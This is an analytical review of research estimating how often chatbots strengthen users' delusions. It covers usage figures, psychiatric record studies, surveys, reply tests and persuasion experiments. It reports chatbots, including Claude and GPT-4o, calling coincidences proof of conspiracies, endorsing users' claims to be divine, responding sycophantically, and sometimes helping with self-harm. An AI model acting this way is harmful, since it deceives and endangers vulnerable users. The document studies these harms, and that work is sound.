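Some of these conversations closely resemble the published cases. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations often ran to 30 or 50 exchanges, and users grew more suspicious and asked questions such as "am I crazy?" In another group, Claude endorsed users' claims to be prophets, divine beings or God.

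Many other conversations had little to do with delusions. In those rated moderate or severe, the distortion was most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. For example, a woman who asks whether her former boyfriend still loves her and gets a confident yes has received a distorted picture of reality, but she isn't deluded.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that users had adopted a false belief, such as actions based on it. They found it in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100. They looked in moderate conversations as well as severe ones, so dividing this figure by the 0.076% of conversations that were severe, which gives 63%, doesn't show how many severe conversations did damage. They consider 0.048% a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief may never return to tell Claude.

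The ratings are also imprecise. The model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a human's "moderate". If moderate conversations were five times as common as severe ones, and the model rated a tenth of them one level too high, about a third of the conversations it rated severe would be moderate.

### Why users and conversations are not comparable

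OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so their similarity is a coincidence. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and seven of the 10,000 conversations, or 0.07%, are severe. If one person had all seven, 0.1% of users would be affected, but if seven people had one each, 0.7% would be. Estimating the share of users affected therefore requires knowing how the severe conversations are distributed among them.

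Another difference is that OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, while the Anthropic study rated Claude's replies. Each figure could therefore include cases that the other does not. OpenAI's could include a man who writes that his neighbours are stealing his thoughts, even if the chatbot calmly replies that this is impossible, and Anthropic's could include a man with no symptoms who receives an invented fact.

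The rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the harms Sharma and colleagues studied. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if Claude behaved the same. The results therefore may not apply to a chatbot that people use more for companionship and less for programming.

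Press coverage has blurred these distinctions. Tangermann, in *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, wrote that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion". That figure was the share of conversations with severe potential for distortion, and even users who did adopt a false belief were not necessarily experiencing psychosis.

### Patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began searching their records after seeing more patients arrive with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026.

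The researchers extracted notes that contained AI-related keywords and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. After they read the notes and discarded accidental matches, 73 patients remained. Of these, 17 had used AI for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions that involved AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, which is what Bergson and colleagues mean by "AI psychosis". These 28 patients made up 0.013% of the mental health patients, or 1 in 7,700, with a margin of error from about 0.009% to 0.019%.

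The denominator includes everyone who received mental health care, and most of these people presumably never had psychosis. If 5% of them did, the rate among patients with psychosis would be 0.26%, or 1 in 385. Bergson and colleagues also write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. It is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, but there is no reason to expect a share of patients over more than three years to match a share of messages.

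Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 whose delusions merely involved AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about their strange new experiences and may turn to a chatbot. The way doctors investigate could also contribute, because a doctor will look for a cause of new psychosis and may attribute it to the chatbot, while a relapse in someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years seems to need less explanation.

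The researchers also sorted the cases by the four roles that Torous and his colleagues proposed. The chatbot was an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms, in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three. One case fitted none of the roles, and no chatbot was a co-author. Many patients could be in a first episode even though few chatbots were catalysts, because a first episode can begin before the chatbot becomes involved. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of those in a first episode of psychosis had an earlier admission.

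Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The 23 months after its release made up 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would be expected in those months if cases were spread evenly. The model could have caused the excess, but so could growth in the number of chatbot users or doctors starting to read about such cases.

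### Patients in Denmark

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, which appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of these patients, or 0.07% of the 53,974. Delusions were the main problem for 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

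The 11 patients with delusions are 0.020% of the total, or 1 in 4,900. This is higher than the Vanderbilt rate, but with only 11 cases the margin of error runs from 0.010% to 0.036%, so the difference could be due to chance. The definitions also differ. The Danish researchers counted patients if the chatbot had *potentially* contributed to their symptoms, and they did not require a diagnosis of psychotic disorder.

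### What medical notes leave out

Both counts are probably far too low, because notes mention chatbots only if a patient or relative brings them up or a clinician asks, and the Danish clinicians didn't ask systematically. Only 0.23% of their patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot at all. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. If even 10% of the Danish patients had used one during the study, that would be about 5,400 people, and 98% of them would have had no note mentioning it.

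The 30% share of patients harmed (38 of 126) also applies only to patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, not to all patients who use one. Clinicians have much more reason to write about a chatbot that told a patient he was being followed than about one that helped him write a shopping list.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use AI, notes that some keep quiet about what they told the chatbot, so even patients who admit to using one may leave out important details. Doctors can also miss a link between chatbot use and psychosis. The Observer described a man, Jim, whose doctors took months to conclude that long chatbot use had brought on his psychotic episode.

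The Danish search would also have missed notes that mentioned only "AI" or named another chatbot, such as Gemini or Replika. Both studies began when hardly anyone used chatbots, so many patients in the denominators had little chance of being harmed by one. Neither study could find people who never sought treatment. In Aarhus University's press release *New research*, Østergaard called the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg", though he attributed part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

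Asking clinicians directly gives a much higher figure. The American Psychological Association surveyed American psychologists in April 2026, and PsyPost reports that 15% had patients who developed distorted thinking or delusions related to chatbots. The share of patients affected could be far smaller than 15%. If each psychologist saw 50 patients a year, about 1 in 300 patients would have to be affected for 15% of psychologists to see at least one case. "Distorted thinking" is also a much broader category than psychosis, and psychologists who had seen such a patient may have been more likely to answer the survey. But the question prompted psychologists to recall cases they might never have written down.

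Counts can also be too high, because a clinician who has read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for an illness that was already developing. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes an effort to learn more from users' conversations with chatbots.

### A survey about friends and relatives

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to include people who never reach a clinic. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he asked his readers in 2025 whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He didn't reveal the topic in advance, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, reporting 77 cases in total.

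To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends. That makes 150 people per respondent and 623,400 in total, so 77 cases is a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly incidence and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

The obvious weakness is the assumption that each respondent considered 150 contacts, since people don't keep lists of their 100 closest friends. Alexander tested this assumption by asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. If respondents had been thinking of only 75 people, both answers would have come out at about half the known rates. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, compared with a true rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, compared with 1.3%. These small shortfalls suggest that respondents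 had somewhat fewer than 150 people in mind. Correcting for them would raise the estimated rate from 1 in 8,000 to between 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 6,000.

But the test doesn't show that people can accurately report psychosis among their friends. People know which of their friends are called Michael, but they may miss delusions that a friend hides, which would make the count too low. The count could also be too high, because a dramatic story about a distant acquaintance is easy to remember and a respondent might count that person as close, which is unlikely to happen with a distant acquaintance called Michael.

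The descriptions that respondents gave show how loose the 1 in 8,000 is. Alexander could classify 66 of them. Six didn't seem psychotic at all, for example because the person only treated the AI as a romantic partner. The remaining 60 fell into four groups:

| Person described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia, or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
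| No known risk factor; developed odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; now fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last six of the 60 cases meet Alexander's strict definition of AI psychosis, so he divided the loose rate by ten to get 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, the margin of error is wide, from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 210,000. Respondents may also not have known about a friend's earlier illness or drug use, which would make the strict rate too high.

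The strict definition is too narrow for counting cases of amplification. It leaves out the 19 people who already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder, even though a chatbot may have strengthened their delusions. It would also exclude anyone like Ms. A whose friends mentioned her stimulant use or magical thinking. The loose definition fits better, but it includes people whose delusions would have been just as strong without a chatbot.

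Readers of Astral Codex Ten are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people. Alexander guessed that the effects of these differences roughly cancel out, and he found no difference between American and other respondents. The denominator also includes people who never use chatbots. If half of the respondents' contacts used one, the rate among users under the loose definition would be about 1 in 4,000.

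### Collections of reported cases

Some researchers have collected cases without knowing the size of the population they came from. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. About half came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports (55%) described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of the 102 and persecutory ones in 35. Four of the 185 reports described a death by suicide.

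These percentages describe people who contacted a support group, and some depend on which questions the group asked. Belief that the AI was conscious was the most common theme, in 47 of the 102 reports, but the form for relatives had a question about that belief and no other. It had no question about whether the chatbot had agreed with the person, so the count of 50 cases of validation may be too low. The clinicians also often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion. Morrin and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be used to estimate prevalence or prove causation.

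The research organisation RAND also collected cases for *Manipulating minds*, a national security study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* puts the total at 49 documented cases, about half in people with earlier mental health conditions. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* instead reports that most had such conditions, and adds that the evidence is too limited to determine the scale of the problem.

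Collections like these can reveal patterns worth investigating, such as how often people with no known history of illness are affected, but the answer depends on who reports the case. In the Human Line Project's reports, 55% of the people who wrote about themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those who wrote about someone else.

### Comparing the counts

The table gives the rates together. Counts marked "about" are calculated from published percentages or from Alexander's rounded rate.

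| Source | Cases | Out of | Period | Rate | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 560,000 users | 800 million weekly users | One week, 2025 | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | Not published | All messages | 2025 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | The same signs in a single message |
| Sharma and colleagues | About 1,140 conversations | 1.5 million conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or fabricated information |
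| Sharma and colleagues | About 720 conversations | 1.5 million conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) | Evidence that the user adopted a distorted belief |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 – April 2026 | 0.013% (1 in 7,700) | Psychotic disorder, worsened by chatbot use |
| Danish study, all harms | 38 patients | 53,974 psychiatric patients | September 2022 – June 2025 | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | Chatbot possibly harmed the patient's mental health |
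| Danish study, delusions | 11 patients | 53,974 psychiatric patients | September 2022 – June 2025 | 0.020% (1 in 4,900) | The same, with delusions as the main problem |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | 77 people | 623,400 assumed contacts | About a year | 0.012% (1 in 8,000) | Signs of AI psychosis that a friend noticed |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | About 6 people | 623,400 assumed contacts | About a year | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | Fully psychotic, with no known earlier risk factor |
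| Morrin and colleagues | 102 reports with delusions | Unknown | August 2025 – February 2026 | None | Delusions in a report to a support group |
| Treyger and colleagues | 49 people | Unknown | Not stated | None | Documented case of "AI-induced psychosis" |

Several of these rates are similar only by coincidence. For example, the Vanderbilt rate is almost the same as Alexander's loose rate, but the Vanderbilt rate is a share of psychiatric patients and Alexander's is a share of people in general. Psychiatric patients should be affected much more often, so if Alexander's rate is about right, most cases must be missing from the Vanderbilt notes.

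The Danish records provide a rough check on Alexander's estimates. The region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so his loose rate would mean about 175 cases a year and his strict rate 14. The notes contain 11 cases involving delusions in nearly three years, or about four a year. Real differences explain part of the gap. Many of Alexander's cases were eccentric rather than ill and would never have seen a psychiatrist, and Danes may have used chatbots less at the time. The rest could come from missing notes or from readers who reported too many cases, and the data can't separate the two.

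OpenAI's rate is about six times Alexander's loose rate, although it covers a week instead of a year. False alarms may explain some of the difference. A company can also see what people write in private, including delusions that their friends never hear about. The main reason is probably that OpenAI counted everyone with signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them, while Alexander asked specifically about AI psychosis. None of the counts compares chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, so none can show how many cases would not have occurred without chatbots.

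Clinicians disagree about how often they see such patients. Torous, who never saw the wave of patients he had expected, told the Harvard Gazette that people are generally not arriving at hospitals and saying "AI caused this". But The Observer reported "a growing wave of psychiatric emergencies", and the Vanderbilt clinicians had noticed an increase before they began counting. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experiences of patients' chatbot use, most of them negative.

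These accounts can be reconciled. Vanderbilt's 28 cases in 40 months is fewer than one a month for the whole medical center, so a psychiatrist at a single clinic could easily see none. Alexander's strict rate would also be hard to notice. About 27 in 100,000 people receive a first diagnosis of psychotic disorder each year, so one extra case per 100,000 would give a clinic with 50 new patients a year about two more. Torous's experience is good evidence that chatbots have not doubled the number of people arriving with a first episode. But it is weak evidence about patients already in treatment whose delusions have grown firmer, because clinicians may not have asked them about chatbots.

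## Tests of whether chatbots strengthen delusional beliefs

Estimating harm requires an effect size as well as the number of susceptible users. If chatbots double the risk that a suspicion becomes a delusion, half of such cases among users would not have happened without them. If they raise the risk by a tenth, this is true of only one case in eleven. Researchers can't get the effect size from counts of cases, so they have tested chatbots' replies, analysed the chat logs of people who had delusions, simulated users and run experiments on volunteers.

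### The proposed feedback loop

Much of this research tests part of a feedback loop that Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described in *Technological folie à deux* (2025). *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Suppose a man suspects that his neighbour's porch light is flashing messages at him, and he tells a chatbot. The chatbot treats the idea as plausible and elaborates on it, perhaps by offering to look for a pattern in the flashes. It does this partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. A chatbot also bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its earlier agreement makes further agreement more likely. The man comes back the next evening, more convinced, with a list of times the light flashed, which gives the chatbot more to elaborate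 on.

Augustin and colleagues add that chatbots mirror a user's wording and tailor content to that user, which could make the replies more convincing. The loop can also stop at any step, for example if the chatbot disagrees or the man loses interest.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who always updates beliefs correctly on the evidence. Even this ideal user could spiral into a false belief. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, presumably because the chatbot could still choose facts that suited the user. The simulation shows that such spirals are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

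### Tests of chatbots' replies

The easiest step to test is whether chatbots affirm delusional ideas. Shen and colleagues tested this in a March 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), they gave each of three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts that suggested psychosis, for example through suspicious or grandiose ideas, and 79 neutral prompts of similar length. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the 474 replies were. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for neutral ones with the free version, and about nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version.

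These ratios compare prompts rather than people, so they don't directly measure the risk of becoming deluded. They are large partly because it is hard to reply inappropriately to a neutral prompt. If 2% of the replies to neutral prompts were less than fully appropriate, ratios of 43 and 9 would mean that about 47% and 16% of the replies to psychotic prompts were. The ratings also combine several requirements, including not reinforcing the belief, conveying urgency and suggesting where to get help, so a reply could score badly without endorsing a delusion. Shen and colleagues plan to study these requirements separately.

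An earlier test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), used whole conversations. A clinician wrote 16 scripts of 12 user messages each, in which the user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, develops a delusion and finally asks for help with a harmful plan. The researchers ran the scripts on eight models. Another model scored the replies 0 if they challenged the delusion, 1 if they neither challenged nor confirmed it and 2 if they agreed with it.

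The average score was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.88, which implies that about 44% of replies challenged the delusion, about 35% agreed with it, and about 21% did neither. The models differed greatly, from an average of 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5 at 0.42 and GPT-4o at 1.08. They did worse when the scripted user only hinted at delusions and harmful plans. The user in these scripts becomes more deluded whatever the chatbot writes, so the test can't show that a reply made anyone worse.

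In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used real messages from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They selected 589 conversation excerpts, most up to 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown behaviour linked to delusions. They then gave other models each conversation up to a certain user message, asked for the next reply and had an AI judge check it. The table shows how often two kinds of behaviour appeared. The first includes endorsing a delusion, and the second is helping with self-harm or violence.

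| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Facilitates harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o also wrote most of the original replies, so the drop from 86.2% to 50.3% is not progress. The researchers had picked moments when it behaved badly, and a second attempt would go better by chance alone. The original app may also have used hidden instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out. A fairer measure of progress is the fall of more than two thirds from GPT-4o's second attempt to GPT-5.4.

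The rates still differ more than sixfold between the models in the table, and larger models aren't always better. A low rate can also be misleading, because the small model Qwen3.5-9B showed delusional behaviour in only about 13% of cases but discouraged self-harm or violence in 5.0%, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Moore and colleagues did not test any models released in autumn 2026, so the current range is unknown.

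They also found evidence that conversation history affects chatbots' replies. When they added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after they allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Tests with short conversations therefore probably understate the problem for people who have long conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that most tests also use the interface for software developers, not the apps ordinary people use.

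Even better tests of this kind would measure only the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users' beliefs. The man with the porch light may ignore a reply that agrees with his suspicion, or he may take a careful correction as proof that the chatbot is part of the plot.

### Logs of people who had delusions

The messages in DelusionEval come from chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed in March 2026 in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots, and many of these people were found through the Human Line Project. Software labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as falsely presenting the chatbot as sentient, and more than 80% as showing signs of sycophancy.

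The 80% figure is hard to interpret without logs from people who stayed well. If chatbots are equally sycophantic with everyone, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people had delusions and most users don't. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no delusions, so the collection can't show how common delusions are among people who feel harmed. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were more frequent in longer conversations, but they could be a cause or a result of heavy use. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn by March 2026, according to Business Standard (2026).

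Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to study who influences whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. They estimated the influence separately for each direction. The table gives its half-life as the number of messages the influenced side sends before the influence falls by half. The last column converts the average influence into odds.

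| Direction of influence | Half-life | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 messages | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 messages | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 messages | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 messages | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a message or two. The largest effect, on average, was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, as the proposed loop predicts. The statistical model also fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user.

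That is evidence for a loop, but not proof, because one message can predict another without causing it. A user who hasn't slept for two nights may write stranger and stranger messages, and the chatbot's replies may simply reflect this. The labelling could also exaggerate the chatbot's influence. The software judged each message together with the three before it, so a user's "yes, exactly" could count as delusional only because of what the chatbot had just written. Human raters agreed with the software on about two thirds of the user messages it labelled delusional.

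The figure of 1.5 for the chatbot's influence on the user applies to single messages from 19 people who all had delusions. It is not the relative risk of becoming deluded for chatbot users compared with non-users, and it doesn't measure whether these 19 people were more convinced of their delusions a week later.

### Simulated users

Simulations let researchers put the same simulated user through different conversations, which they can't do with real people. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used posts by 1,166 Reddit users who were very active in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. A comparison group posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small AI model read five of a person's posts and imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models.

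Another program scored the delusion-related language in each turn from 0 to 1. With GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for the imitated users from the first group and fell by 0.013 for the others. The rise can't have been steady, because the first group's average score was 0.75 and a steady rise would have taken it past 1 before the end. When the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score at every turn, the first group's scores fell by 0.019 per turn instead, which shows that the chatbot's replies changed what the imitated users wrote.

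But the score partly measures the topic. The researchers trained the scoring program on posts from these communities, so a conversation that stays on feeling unreal will score higher than one about recipes, even if the person is becoming calmer. Feeling unreal is also not a delusion. A more basic problem is that a simulated user has no beliefs to strengthen. It continues in the style of five posts and the conversation so far, while a real person may get bored, go to bed or talk to someone who disagrees.

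Dohnány and colleagues' own simulation has the same weakness. They used GPT-4o-mini to play both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, but the researchers had told the model how paranoid to make the user and, in some conversations, to make the chatbot reinforce paranoia.

### Experiments on people's beliefs

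Randomised experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change in belief, but none seem to have been done with people who have delusions or psychotic experiences. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke delusional episodes deliberately. The closest experiments use ordinary opinions, puzzles and conspiracy theories.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments. In the first, people discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed either to validate their views or to question them, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their certainty before and after. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that across the three experiments, with about 3,000 people, validating chatbots made people more certain of their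 political views and made those views more extreme. Chatbots that disagreed did not make views less extreme, and people enjoyed them less.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), volunteers tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI. Suppose the rule allows any number, but a volunteer guesses that it allows only even ones. An agreeable AI that keeps supplying even numbers will make the volunteer more confident in the wrong rule, although every example fits the real one. The experiment found that volunteers became falsely certain in this way.

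A larger set of experiments shows how far a chatbot can move people's beliefs when instructed to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

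| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points even among people whose chatbot was supposed to promote them. As in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, accurate claims alone could still mislead people, though much less. In the experiment with no safeguards, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the change, bringing belief to 5.8 points below where it had started.

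People who trusted AI more changed their minds more easily in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If this also held for delusional ideas, heavy use would predict risk less well than the published cases suggest. However, these chatbots were instructed to persuade people, unlike ordinary chatbots. The researchers also chose undecided people, who each had one short conversation about a public event, so the results may not apply to someone who spends weeks discussing a private suspicion.

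Chatbots can also weaken firmly held false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and whose confidence in it averaged about 81 out of 100. After GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in a conversation with them, their confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something else. Of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The effect was not noticeably weaker among the most convinced participants.

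This worked because the chatbot could draw on relevant facts. In another experiment, an earlier model reduced belief by 10.9 points when it could use evidence but only 3.8 points when the researchers told it not to. A chatbot has evidence about the moon landings but none about the neighbour's porch light, so it may be much less effective against a private delusion. Conspiracy theories also don't usually count as delusions, partly because other people share them. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that contradicting a delusion often fails. Still, some users with milder suspicions could benefit from a chatbot that points out a more likely explanation, and an estimate that counts only harm would miss them.

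### The missing relative risk

None of these studies provides a relative risk that could be used in an estimate. The conspiracy experiments come closest because they randomised people, but their average rise of 12 points can't be converted into a number of people who would become delusional. In the experiment without safeguards, only 7% of those whose chatbot promoted the theory moved 40 points or more towards it, and even they had not necessarily become delusional. In the wider literature, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual and one a test of chatbots' replies.

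A trial that counted first diagnoses of psychotic disorder would have to be very large, because probably only about 0.08% of people with psychotic experiences receive one each year. Researchers would have to follow nearly 60,000 such people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial that measured conviction, preoccupation and distress could be much smaller, because these can change in anyone who holds an odd belief. It could compare an ordinary chatbot with a more cautious one, so that nobody would face a greater risk than they already do.

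Until someone runs such a trial, any relative risk used in an estimate is an assumption, and the evidence doesn't rule out a value of 1, meaning no average effect. Torous's experience makes a doubling of first episodes unlikely, but no comparable evidence limits how large the effect could be on existing symptoms, which worsened in most of the Vanderbilt cases.

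## Building the estimate: from all users to those at risk

An estimate of harm needs four numbers: the prevalence of psychotic experiences, the incidence of psychotic disorder, the share of people who use chatbots heavily, and the effect of heavy use on the risk of illness. Surveys and incidence studies give rough values for the first three. Nobody has measured the effect of heavy use, so any estimate has to assume a value for it.

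The estimates here are for one billion weekly chatbot users, because a round number is easy to rescale. For ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, each count would be a fifth higher.

### Susceptible users per billion

Multiplying a billion users by the prevalence under each definition gives the number who are susceptible. The prevalence figures for psychotic and delusional experiences come from McGrath and colleagues, the figure for clinical high risk from Salazar de Pablo and colleagues, and the figure for a high score on the PQ-B, a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis, from Buck and Maheux. The last column shows how far each count could be off because the researchers questioned a limited number of people.

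| Definition of "susceptible" | Share | Users per billion | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional experience ever | 1.3% | 13 million | 11–15 million |
| Clinical high risk | 1.7% | 17 million | 10–29 million |
| Any psychotic experience in the past year | 2.0% | 20 million | 18–22 million |
| Any psychotic experience ever | 5.8% | 58 million | 54–62 million |
| High PQ-B score | 28% | 280 million | 250–310 million |

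The highest count, 280 million for high PQ-B scores, is more than 20 times the lowest, 13 million. Sampling error explains almost none of this gap, so larger surveys would not narrow it. If McGrath and colleagues had surveyed four times as many people, the range around 13 million would only shrink to about 12–14 million.

The gap exists because the definitions cover different people. In Swiss telephone interviews, Schultze-Lutter and Michel found that 21.1% of participants had at some time had symptoms that can indicate risk of psychosis. Among a billion users, that would be 211 million people, compared with 138 million with current symptoms, 24 million who met a criterion for clinical high risk and 11 million who met the narrower European criteria. Even with a complete record of every user's experiences, researchers would still have to decide whether a man is susceptible if he once thought,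 years ago, that his neighbour was plotting against him. A study measuring how people in each group respond to a chatbot could help them decide.

The 280 million figure is the least credible of the five counts. It depends on a billion people around the world resembling Americans aged 18 to 25 who take paid online surveys. A high score is also weak evidence of risk. If 1.7% of the people in that sample were at clinical high risk and every one of them scored high, they would make up only about 6% of the high scorers.

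Counting people by what they believe would produce an even stranger estimate. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said AI systems are already conscious. That share of a billion users would be 100 to 200 million people. Many of the delusions reported to the Human Line Project involved this belief, but holding such a common belief doesn't by itself make anyone deluded.

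The most reasonable central estimate is the 13 million who have had a delusional experience, or about 17 million counting the people McGrath and colleagues excluded as probably ill.

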